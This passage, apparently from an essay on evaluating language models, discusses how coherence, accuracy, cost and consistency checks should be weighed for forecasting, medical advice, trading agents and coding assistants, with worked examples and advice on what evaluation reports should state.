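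In *Axiomatic and ecological rationality*, Rich proposes a hybrid that applies the axioms to the processes people might use, whereas the usual axiomatic approach applies them to behaviour. A medical assistant that answers the same question about a diagnosis differently for a child and a doctor may still be following one sensible rule. The evaluator then has to identify that rule, which is hard when only the answers are visible.

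### Five facts that should decide

The three forecasters suggest what an evaluator needs to find out before choosing a standard. We needed outcomes to calculate the Brier scores. B's inconsistency cost money only when someone could trade on it, and B's advantage over A depended on the climate. C's extra cost mattered to one user but not to another. Two people planning a joint event will get conflicting forecasts if one asks B about rain and the other asks B about dry weather.

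Here is how these facts might apply to four uses of a language model:

| | Long-range forecasting | Medical advice | Trading agent | Coding assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can we observe outcomes? | not for years | partly | yes, often quickly | often, by running the code |
| Can someone exploit inconsistency? | rarely | sometimes | yes | rarely |
| Is the environment known and stable? | no | fairly, within one clinic | no, other traders adapt | fairly, within one project |
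| Does computing cost matter? | little | mainly when delay is dangerous | yes | yes |
| Must answers agree across users? | yes, if they plan together | yes | only across its own trades | within a team |

For long-range forecasts, coherence checks are among the few tests available now. An evaluator can ask a model to predict the men's 100-metre world record in several future years and check that the predicted times never rise, since a record can only stay the same or get faster. When Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-4 questions of this kind in 2023, 16% of its sets of answers seriously broke this rule. The evaluator should also score the model on similar questions that will resolve within months. Neither test guarantees that the model's long-range forecasts will be right. Fluri and colleagues also acknowledge that their method isn't designed for forecasts that affect what they predict, such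 as a famine warning that leads governments to send food and may prevent the famine.

For medical advice, accuracy should come first, with more weight on the most harmful mistakes. The test cases should resemble the patients the model will advise, because a model that suits a specialist hospital may raise too many alarms in a general practice. Doctors often can't observe what would have happened under another treatment, but consistency checks can partly make up for this. An evaluator could adapt the bail test by adding a warning sign to a patient's description and checking that the advice never becomes less urgent. Consistency also matters for fairness, since two patients with the same symptoms shouldn't get different treatment because one of them writes more fluently. And if the advice depends on the wording, a patient who wants a particular drug can keep rephrasing the request until the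 model agrees.

A trading agent needs to be both coherent and accurate. An evaluator should measure its profit after all costs, using data from after its training, and have an opponent try to exploit its prices. The test should cover the whole system, because ordinary software can correct incoherent prices, such as 0.7 for an event and 0.4 for its negation, before anyone trades on them. Even a long record of profit is weak evidence of how the agent will perform, since other traders may learn to anticipate it.

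The choice of model for a coding assistant depends largely on how well the user can detect mistakes. Suppose one model solves 80% of tasks at $1 per attempt and another solves 60% at 20 cents. If automatic tests catch every failure and each new attempt has the same chance of success, the user can retry until an attempt succeeds. A working solution then costs an average of $1.25 with the first model and 33 cents with the second. But if the tests miss every failure and each failure later costs $10 to repair, the average cost per task is $3.00 with the first model and $4.20 with the second. Consistency matters less, though a team would have trouble if the assistant gave its members incompatible designs for the same program.

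### What an evaluation report should state

An evaluator should first state what the model is for and how much each kind of mistake matters. The evaluation report should then describe where the questions came from and how the evaluator chose them, so that readers can judge whether the results apply to their own use. It should also give the score of a simple baseline, such as always stating the base rate.

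To interpret a coherence result, readers need to know which rules the evaluator checked, whether the model saw the related questions together, and whether a model that always answers 50% would pass. They also need to know what role the model was playing. Andrews cites work by Wen in which models made substantially less consistent choices when given specialist roles, such as economist or biotechnology expert.

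The report should give the price, the time taken and the reasoning setting, preferably with results at several levels of cost. Readers can then decide for themselves how much money a gain in accuracy is worth. For the same reason, it is better to report coherence, accuracy and cost separately than to combine them into one rationality score.

A report on B, for example, could give B's mean Brier score as 0.215 on equal numbers of questions about rain and no rain, in a town where it rains on 70% of days. Always answering 0.7 and 0.3 would have scored 0.21. B's probabilities for rain and no rain add up to 1.1, so an opponent could make a guaranteed 5 cents per dollar staked if B traded at those prices. Because B gives the same forecast every day, it can't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.
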